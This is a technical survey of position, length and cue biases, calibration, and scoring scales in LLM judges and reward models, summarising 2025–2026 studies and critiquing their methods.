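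If a judge's verdict flips when the two responses swap places, the judge might favour the first position or the second, or it might rate the responses so closely that any change to the prompt changes the verdict. Many researchers therefore also measure how often a judge picks the first response, which should be 50% if every pair appears in both orders. But a biased judge can also score 50%. For example, a judge that always picked the first of two poems and the second of two proofs would score 50% on an even mix of poems and proofs, even though its verdict would flip on every pair.

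*Who Judges Matters* (2026) connects the two measures. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q. It flips whenever it picks the same position both times, so

flip rate = q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge ignored content and chose the first answer with probability q, swapping the order of the answers would flip its preference on a fraction q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is never below 0.5. A Gemma judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to a q of about 0.88. A Qwen judge flipped on 42.1%, which is too low to come from position alone and could reflect either mild position bias or ordinary uncertainty about the content.

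If the judge's probabilities are available, two runs are enough to separate its preference from the effect of position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do this with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. They assume that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If L₁ is the log-odds for A when A comes first and L₂ the log-odds for A when it comes second, then

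preference = (L₁ + L₂) / 2
position effect = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

Suppose a judge chooses A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the judge's preference for A, and half their difference, 1.30, is the position effect. Without the position effect, the judge would choose A 71% of the time.

In this model, swapping the order changes the more likely choice only when the position effect is larger than the preference, so flips should occur mostly on pairs of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports this pattern for six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, but its verdicts on the other pairs were enough to rank the texts about as well as much more consistent judges did. Treating a flip as a tie is reasonable for close pairs but wrong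 for pairs that people rated far apart, and every judge flipped on a few of those.

*AgentLens* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to judges that score how much better one coding agent is than another. If the judge puts agent A 3 points ahead when A comes first and 1 point ahead when A comes second, A's stable lead is 2 points, and the order adds or subtracts 1. In a comparison between a strong and a weak agent, swapping the order did not change which agent was ahead on any of the five metrics.

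### How large is position bias in recent judges?

Researchers documented position bias with MT-Bench in 2023, and soon afterwards showed that it could change which model ranked higher. Many newer judges have little overall preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the share of first-position choices is from 50%:

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
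|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Frontier and reasoning models generally had the lowest figures, but reasoning did not guarantee a low one. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both missed the researchers' target of 5 points.

Soumik's 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the 2024 paper of the same name) goes further and calls position bias negligible in all five judges it covers. Soumik showed the judges two identical responses and subtracted the share of second-position choices from the share of first-position choices. The difference never exceeded 0.04. But identical responses are an easy test because a judge can recognise them and declare a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this test, although its choices were 12.5 points from an even split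 on real pairs.

Single verdicts can be unstable even when the overall preference for one position is small. In *mimeo* (2026), three models compared pieces of advice in both orders. Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict both times in 54% to 88% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra Pro in 54% to 79%, and Grok 4.6 in 60% to 93%, depending on the experiment and on whether the question was about quality or agreement with an expert. The models could also declare ties, so some changes may be between a narrow win and a tie.

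The order of the items in a rubric can also affect the scores given by judges that rate one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rankings based on a fixed order with rankings balanced across orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least position bias of the judges tested, the two rankings had different top responses for 21% to 38% of prompts. For picking the top response, the average bias matters less than how much individual scores move.

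Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of judge runs. Shaik and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge's activations, recorded just before its first verdict, could predict whether that verdict would flip when the order was swapped. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen flip than to a randomly chosen stable verdict, where guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes on the activations scored 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its logits, its choice and the lengths of the responses. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. Users could use them to choose which pairs to run again, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many runs this would save.

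### Measuring length bias

Length is harder to test than position, because longer answers often contain more useful information. One measure, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses for judges of text and images, divides the pairs by which answer is right:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A judge that scores 80% on the first group and 55% on the second has a length bias of 25 points. But the two groups contain different questions, so part of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

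For a cleaner comparison, Soumik expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's result is a margin of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer had been cut off, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

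By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* finds almost no correlation between length and verdict for the two Gemini models (0.0025 and 0.0009). But a correlation across ordinary pairs can hide a preference for padding, because the responses also differ in other ways. The rewriting test is better evidence of length's own effect, although it covers only 50 answers.

When a judge scores single answers, shortening can matter more than lengthening. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They altered one surface cue at a time, in a direction meant to look better or worse, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. These are the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores for the original answers averaged 5.84:

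| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Note on earlier reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Note on the author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations added, or marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Note that the answer was revised, or never reviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Label naming GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
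| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

In all seven judges, unfavourable cues had a larger average effect than favourable ones. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

Some of these cues, such as a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful, would be legitimate evidence if they were true. To show that the drops were biased, Xu and colleagues had people compare the original and altered answers, and the raters found them equally good. But the raters saw both versions side by side, so for most cues they could see that the text was otherwise the same, while the judge saw only one version. The case for bias is stronger for wording, because a shorter sentence with the same content is no reason to expect a poor answer.

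### Finding a bias direction

Xu and colleagues also looked for these biases in the activations of three of the judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. For each cue and layer, they estimated a bias direction as follows:

1. They ran the judge on the original and the altered answer and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the score.
2. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
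3. They subtracted the original activation from the altered one in each pair and summarised the differences, for example by their average or by their main direction of variation under PCA. As an alternative, they trained a linear classifier to separate original activations from strongly shifted ones, and used its weight vector.
4. They scaled the resulting vector to length 1, which gives the direction v.

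Similar methods produced nearly the same direction (cosines of at least 0.91), but the directions from a difference-based method and a classifier-based one were only moderately similar (0.55 to 0.65). A single direction is also a simplification, since the main one explained 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences and the first five explained 84% to 89%.

To steer the judge, they replaced an activation h with h + αv. A positive α should make the judge treat an unaltered answer as if it contained the cue, and a negative α should undo the cue's effect on an altered answer. The table shows how far the distribution of Llama's scores moved, in points on the 10-point scale:

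| Unfavourable cue | Altering the text | Steering along v | Random direction, same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Shorter wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Unreviewed answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 |

Steering along the direction moved the scores at least six times as far as steering along a random one. For three cues, none of them length, subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the altered and original answers' scores. On answers that the researchers had not used to estimate the direction, it removed 45% to 54%. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9% to 15%. The researchers applied the subtraction to answers whose scores had already dropped by at least 2 points, so the experiment doesn't show how it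 would affect answers that the judge had scored fairly.

The researchers themselves caution that a direction which can move scores need not be the route by which the cue normally moves them. Two details of the experiment make this more than a formality:

- **Steering happened late.** The strongest effects came from the last layer or the one before it, where little computation remains. A vector added there can change the score almost directly, as in Nadaf's experiments on reward models. A random vector would have little effect because it is nearly at right angles to the directions that the output step reads.
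- **The pairs were chosen by their scores.** Every pair used to estimate an unfavourable direction involved a drop of at least 2 points, so the direction may partly represent "lower score" whatever the cue.

As a further control, the researchers steered with directions taken from other cues. The scores moved 39% to 45% as far as they did with the matching direction, which suggests that a substantial part of the effect is shared between cues but more than half is specific to the matching cue.

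### Predicting unfair scores

The same directions helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on how far the activation extended along two bias directions at each layer. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on the other three, where it reached an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only the answer's text and had no training for the task, reached about 0.63. A more flexible model did better on the training benchmarks but worse on the new ones, where its AUC was 0.75.

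The comparison favours the activation-based predictor, because it was trained on labelled examples and GPT-4o-mini was given none. The three test benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven cues, several of them in nearly identical wording. Recognising the cue alone would help a good deal, since a note about unhappy reviewers lowered the score by 1.56 points on average and an emotional tone by only 0.07. A text classifier trained on the same examples might close much of the gap. The result shows that the predictor works on new subjects, but a new kind of cue would be a harder test.

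### Reward models that penalise length

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores, but their length can. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (both averaged about 170 to 180 words), and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. The padding shouldn't change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one.

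The table shows how often each model did so, in percent. The last two columns give the results after the researchers removed a length direction from the activations.

| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Concise, after removal | Padded, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
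| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and chose the padded answers because they were long. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, often prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Part of the drop in accuracy might be justified, since the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padding could have introduced mistakes. But removing the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, which suggests that verbosity was the main cause.

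Hedging had a larger effect on most models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. A model can reasonably score a hedged correct answer slightly below a direct one, but not below a wrong one.

The order of options in the question also affected the scores. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one around. On GSM8K, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. The difference was 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The newer models mostly favoured the first option, and DeBERTa favoured the last.

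### Removing a direction from a reward model

To correct these biases, Fein and colleagues estimated a direction p for each one from the final activations. For length, they subtracted the average activation for concise correct answers from the average for padded ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This operation is called a projection. In a reward model with a linear head, r = w · h + b, its effect on the reward is

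r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The first factor, p · h, measures how strongly the activation expresses the feature, and the second, w · p, measures how much the head changes the score per unit of the feature. If p · h is 4 and w · p is −0.5, the feature was lowering the score by 2 points, and the projection restores them. If w · p is zero, the projection doesn't change the score.

Replacing w with w − (w · p) p gives the same result without changing the activations. The correction is therefore equivalent to a small, permanent edit to the reward direction, after which the activations' component along p no longer affects the score. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first made the bias directions perpendicular to one another so that they did not subtract any overlap twice.

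The projection worked best on hedging. The average hedging penalty, which ranged from 9 to 31 points across models, fell to between −4 and 2. The projection also greatly reduced length bias, except in Skywork Llama 8B, as the table shows. Results for position bias were mixed. On GSM8K, the gap between first and last place in the free-form list fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork Llama 8B.

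Sycophancy, which here means favouring an answer because the user suggested it, was one of the biases that projection did not reliably remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Projection often reduced this, but it also made the models less responsive to correct suggestions. With AllenAI Llama 8B on MMLU, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, while agreement with correct suggestions on questions the model had got wrong fell from 83% to 37%. The activations apparently don't represent harmful agreement in a separate direction from helpful agreement.

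The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical each response was of one model's writing than of nine others', and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A linear classifier could partly recognise style from the activations, and removing one direction did not reliably prevent this, so projecting out a single direction is unlikely to be enough.

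The length correction slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary judgments, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The formal test rules out only a loss of more than 5 points, and the five best models on that benchmark are themselves only about 5 points apart.

### When is length a fair sign of quality?

A correlation between length and reward is not enough to show a bias, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. Earlier work summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) divides a response's chance of winning into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that depends on how much information the response contains. It concludes that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the four newer reward models penalised padding on GSM8K, but their rewards on RewardBench 2 still rose with length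 (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47).

A correction that forces the correlation between length and reward to zero can remove information about quality. Suppose three answers to a history question have 50, 100 and 150 words and deserve rewards of 2, 4 and 6, because the longer answers cover more of the causes. If the correction subtracts the trend with length, all three get the same reward.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) take this approach with a curve instead of a straight line in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. In their reward models, reward rose steeply with length for short responses, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed deduction per word would therefore overcorrect long responses. The researchers fitted a small network to this curve and trained the reward model to rank pairs correctly while keeping its rewards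 uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

The correction lowered accuracy on pairs in which people had chosen the longer response and raised it on the others. People chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a model that ranked by length alone would be right 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to losing this shortcut. That probably explains some of the drop, but accuracy would also fall if people had preferred the longer responses for their content and the corrected model no longer gave that content enough credit. Overall accuracy can't separate the two explanations. Tests like Soumik's could, because a good correction should remove the preference for padded answers and keep the preference for complete answers over truncated ones.

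What a projection removes also depends on the examples used to find the direction. For GSM8K, Fein and colleagues compared padded and concise versions of the same correct answer, so their direction should mostly represent padding. For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, they compared the longest and shortest of 64 responses to the same prompt. Those responses can also differ in content, so this direction is more likely to include useful detail. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that removing a length direction from LLM judges eliminated length bias but did not bring the judges closer to human opinion, which is a reason for caution here.

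For a more direct check, Fein and colleagues measured correctness by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems. Among answers to the same problem, the projection cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias accounted for few of the mistakes on this task.

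## Are the scores calibrated, and does a larger gap mean a stronger preference?

A judge with no position or length bias can still produce misleading numbers. Suppose it rates response A at 8 and response B at 6, and gives a 90% probability that A is better. People might rate A at 6. The judge might be right only 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. And people might prefer A only slightly, even though a two-point gap looks large.

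These errors can occur separately. A judge that rates everything two points too high can still rank every response correctly. A judge can also be rightly certain which response is better when the difference is trivial. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the one without the typo, but only slightly.

### What a reward gap implies

A reward model trained on pairs has no human rating of 8 to match, because its scale has no fixed zero. Its gaps do make predictions, though. This is what the Bradley-Terry formula implies for three responses to one prompt:

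| Rewards | A | B | C | A beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 added to each | 13 | 12 | 11 | 73% | 88% |
| Each doubled | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. Doubling every score changes those probabilities but keeps the ranking, so a benchmark that counts correct choices would give the original and doubled versions the same mark. Only data on how often each response is actually preferred can show which version's probabilities are right. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing reward models on accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour instead of interpreting the raw score as a measure of value.

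In practice, score gaps can imply too much confidence or too little. In Nadaf's tests, Skywork's widest average gap implies near-certainty that the better response wins, while ArmoRM's tiny gaps imply that it wins at most 52.5% of the time, far less often than ArmoRM actually scored it higher.

A simple remedy is to rescale the gaps, which *WildReward* (2026) does with a method called Platt scaling:

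confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

The researchers fitted a and b on half of a labelled set of response pairs and tested the result on the other half, where confidence differed from accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. If a model's gaps are twice as wide as they should be, fitting gives an a of about 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a step like this wherever a decision depends on the probability, as in a safety filter. But using one value of a for all prompts assumes that a gap of 1 means the same for poems as for proofs. Also, a calibrated probability of being right doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

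### How can pair labels teach gaps?

Labels that record only the winner can still teach a model how wide a gap should be, provided that raters disagree. Suppose many people compare A with B and a share p of them choose A. For a gap of d, the average loss is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The expected loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, which means the score gap d equals log(p / (1 − p)). If 73% of people choose A, the best gap is about 1. If 88% do, it is about 2, and if they split evenly, it is 0.

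Most training sets don't contain such votes because large-scale training typically shows each comparison only once, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. When a pair's only label favors A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The model then has to learn the size of the gap from similar pairs. If raters choose the more polite of two responses 60% of the time across thousands of prompts, the model can learn a small gap for politeness without ever seeing a pair twice. Where there is no such pattern to learn, the gap depends largely on training details such as the stopping point.

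Disagreement among raters is also an imperfect measure of strength. If everyone slightly prefers the answer without a typo, the formula gives a huge gap. If half the raters love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite, it gives a gap of zero. If a single AI judge supplies the labels and always returns the same verdict on a given pair, there is no disagreement to learn from.

ResponseRank adds information about strength to the training. It sorts comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the model to leave wider gaps on the stronger ones. If four raters agree on one pair and split three to one on another, the model learns to leave a wider gap on the first pair. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three such signs on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per comparison, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2:

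- Agreement among the raters raised accuracy by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It matched the ordinary model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41).
- The time raters took to answer, which is often shorter for strong preferences, did not help. The raters also had to fill in justifications and other fields, which may have obscured the pattern.

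Another useful baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model trained on all four votes separately, since the formula above shows that it could also learn from disagreement.

These results concern accuracy, so they don't show that the gaps became better measures of preference strength. To test that, the researchers proposed correlating the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. This requires knowing the true gaps, so they used artificial data, where ResponseRank did better than ordinary training. Whether reward models' gaps on real text track how strongly people feel remains largely untested.

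### Calibration on RewardBench 2

There is more evidence on whether reward models are right as often as their gaps imply. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested Bradley-Terry models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on prompts with four responses each, one of which is correct. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two responses turns the four rewards into probabilities with a softmax, so rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

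The researchers then computed the expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that were correct. If predictions averaging 80% are correct 65% of the time, that bin is off by 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

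Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, whereas one small slip can make a proof wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker indicator of correctness in such tasks.

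Calibration error is linked to accuracy partly because of how it is measured. A model that always gave one response 100% and the others 0% would have a calibration error of half its error rate. Its calibration error would be 10 points at 80% accuracy and 5 points at 90%, so a very confident model would look better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes.

The article's formula for the probabilities divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, without exponentiating them first. Taken literally, it would turn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 33%, 0% and 0%. Adding 10 to every reward would change these to 28%, 26%, 23% and 23%, and negative rewards could produce negative probabilities. The omission may be only a slip in notation, since the article mentions elsewhere that models often output logarithms, which need exponentiating first. If the researchers did use raw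 rewards, their results would depend on each model's arbitrary zero point.

### Training with margins and graded labels

A more direct way to widen some gaps is to put a margin m into the loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With no margin, a lead of 1 for the chosen response gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 2, the same lead gives a loss of 1.31, as if the chosen response trailed by 1. The model therefore learns to give pairs with larger margins a wider score gap.

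Earlier methods often needed someone to label how much better the chosen response was. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, avoid this cost in a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their Act-Adaptive Margin comes from the reward model's own ability to predict text:

m = (prediction loss on the rejected response) − (prediction loss on the chosen response)

The margin is large when the model assigns the rejected response a much lower probability than the chosen one. If the chosen response is less likely, the margin is negative and the pair has less influence, which helps when the label is wrong.

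The researchers compared the models' choices with human preferences on two qualities (percentage agreement, averaged over familiar and new characters):

| Training | Consistency with the character | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| With the margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Also trained to predict the dialogue | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Also with extra pairs selected by the model | 69.4 | 68.2 |

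The full method gained about 13 points, of which the margin alone contributed 8.5 and 6.4. But this margin measures how likely the text is, which may not match how strong people's preferences are. The prediction loss, as written, is also summed over all the words, so a longer rejected response would tend to get a larger margin.

Margins can also make calibration worse. If 73% of raters prefer A and the margin is 1 whichever response they choose, the score gap that minimizes the loss rises from 1 to about 1.64. The ordinary formula converts that gap to a win rate of 84%. A model trained with margins therefore needs rescaling before its gaps can be read as probabilities.

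Graded labels can provide a fixed scale, which pairs can't. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two heads. One learns from pairs, and the other learns to predict human scores for qualities such as helpfulness. The second head's loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the human scores, so adding 10 to every prediction would greatly increase the loss.

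*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the reward a fixed scale. Its model assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, as an LLM judge does, and training raises the probability that the chosen response would get the higher rating. If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7, the chosen response scores higher in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the probability is 75%. In a second version, labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" push responses towards the ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively.

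On RewardBench, the researchers tested whether the model's confidence in these three levels matched how often it was right. The calibration error was 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B without this training, 10.6% after training on pairs, and 5.2% with the quality labels. The comparison favours the last version because it had learned those same three levels. It also doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model.

The gains in ranking were smaller. On a role-play test, the average over four measures was 66.3% for Bradley-Terry, 67.9% with a margin, 68.1% for the new model and 70.2% with the quality labels. On four general benchmarks, the labels changed average accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The researchers attribute this to noise in the general labels, most of which came from an AI. The main benefit of the labels seems to be that a score can be interpreted without comparing it to another.

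### Do judges' ratings and confidence match reality?

An LLM judge already has a scale, but it may score more generously than people do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges that rate passages as more relevant than human assessors do. Rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement with people, can't detect such an upward shift, since a judge that added two points to every human score would still have a perfect correlation.

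The same work reports that judges can reverse their preference when two passages swap places and still assign high confidence to both verdicts. If a judge is 90% sure of A in one order and 90% sure of B in the other, only one verdict can be right, so the judge's accuracy over the two runs is 50%.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly reported confidence of 90% to 100% but were right much less often. Across three ways of measuring confidence, the calibration error was 39 to 47 points for GPT-4o, 57 to 67 for GPT-4.1-nano and 65 to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. A judge that is overconfident by 74 points can be right at most about a quarter of the time, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The test must have been very hard for these models, so the figures may not apply to easier comparisons or newer judges. Still, when people use a judge's confidence to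 decide which verdicts to check, overconfidence leads them to check too few.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

A judge's numbers can also conflict with its own choices. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent its preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured two kinds of contradiction using questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard:

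- **Rating against comparison.** The judge rates A higher but doesn't choose it in a direct comparison, or rates the two equally but chooses one.
- **Comparison against comparison.** A set of responses contains a cycle, or the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

TrustJudge changes both the rating and the comparison procedures. For ratings, the judge scores out of 100, and the method uses the expected score. For comparisons, the method runs both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.8 chance of winning and B 0.15 in one order, and A 0.4 and B 0.5 in the other, with the rest on a tie. The usual method records a tie because the two orders have different winners. TrustJudge picks A because its total is 1.2 and B's is 0.65.

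The table shows the percentage of pairs or sets with a contradiction, before and after:

| Judge | Rating against comparison | Sets of four responses | Sets of five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 32.4 → 8.1 | 54.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 7.2 → 1.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 2.8 | 24.3 → 6.0 |

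The first column overstates how often the higher-rated response loses the direct comparison, because it also counts ties, which are common on a five-point scale. For Llama-3.1-70B, using the expected score reduced conflicts to 17.1%, even without changing the five-point scale. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason did much worse than the original, with conflicts in 58.8% of pairs. The researchers suspect that its training on maths damaged its ability to judge.

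Most contradictions between comparisons also involved ties, and breaking ties removes many of them automatically. Suppose a judge ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. If coin flips broke both ties, a cycle would remain only one time in four, so 75% of these contradictions would disappear without any better judgment. TrustJudge removed 73% to 81% of the contradictions in sets of four. The comparison is rough, because coin flips would also create new cycles among responses that had all tied. A coin-flip control would show how much of the improvement comes from better judgment. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose by 1.2 to 6.9 points, but coin flips could raise agreement too, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the correct verdict has a winner, and a coin flip would be right half the time.

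### Correcting ratings with a small set of human scores

A judge can be consistent and still score responses differently from people, so calibrating it requires comparing its ratings with human ratings. If the goal is only an average, the correction is to subtract the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also rated. For example, suppose a judge's ratings of 1,000 responses average 8.1, and on a random 100 of them its ratings are 0.6 higher than people's on average. The corrected average is 7.5.

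Single ratings need a measure of uncertainty as well. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, use conformal prediction, which turns a judge's past errors into a range for the next human score. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Collect human scores for a sample of texts, run the judge on the same texts, and record the log-probability it gives to each rating from 1 to 5.
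2. Set part of the sample aside. On the rest, fit a formula that predicts the human score from these log-probabilities.
3. Apply the formula to the texts set aside and record the size of each error. Suppose there are 99 of them.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, the 90th. Suppose it is 0.9.
5. For a new text, add and subtract this error. If the formula predicts 3.6, the interval runs from 2.7 to 4.5.
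6. If people can give only whole numbers, shrink the interval to 3–4, which loses no possible score. Widening it to 2–5 would be more cautious.

The method guarantees that the interval contains the human score at least 90% of the time on average, however flawed the judge is. The guarantee holds only if the new texts resemble the sample, so a judge calibrated on news summaries would need new human scores for legal advice. Even then, coverage can fall below 90% for some types of text.

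The researchers tested nine more elaborate versions, several of which vary the interval's width from text to text. They recommend using the interval's midpoint as a corrected score. Showing the judge the interval and asking it to rate again did not reliably help.

Some ratings barely narrow down the human score. With GPT-4o mini and a standard version of the method, intervals for summaries averaged 1.15 points for factual consistency but 2.87 for coherence, on a scale that spans only 4 points. On four sets of reasoning problems, they averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points and so excluded little of the scale. Each of these sets had only about 200 examples, half of them used for calibration. Another version gave narrower intervals on these sets, but they contained the human score only 69% to 79% of the time. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges.

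### What if people disagree with one another?

Human ratings are inconsistent, which is a problem for all of these tests because there may be no true 8 to match. For choices between two responses, the target can instead be the share of people who prefer A. If people split evenly, a calibrated model should predict 50%. Thies and colleagues describe earlier work that trains several reward models together so that their combined prediction matches the split among annotators. The gain that Kaufmann and colleagues got from rater agreement is also evidence that disagreement contains information as well as noise.

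The objection is stronger for single ratings. In the summary data that Sheng and colleagues used, the target is the average of three people's scores, and three other people would have given a different average. If individual scores typically vary by 0.8 points around the average of all possible raters, the average of three varies by about 0.46. Even a judge that predicted the average of all possible raters exactly would need an interval about 1.5 points wide to cover 90% of such targets. Part of the intervals' width therefore comes from variation among raters rather than from the judge. Having some people rate the same texts again would help separate the two.

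An average can also hide disagreement. A joke that half of people rate at 5 and half at 1 averages 3, the same as one that everyone rates at 3. A judge that gives a distribution over ratings can represent the first case with two peaks, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents as an advantage over a single reward. To confirm that the peaks reflect real disagreement, researchers would need to compare them with many people's ratings of the same response.

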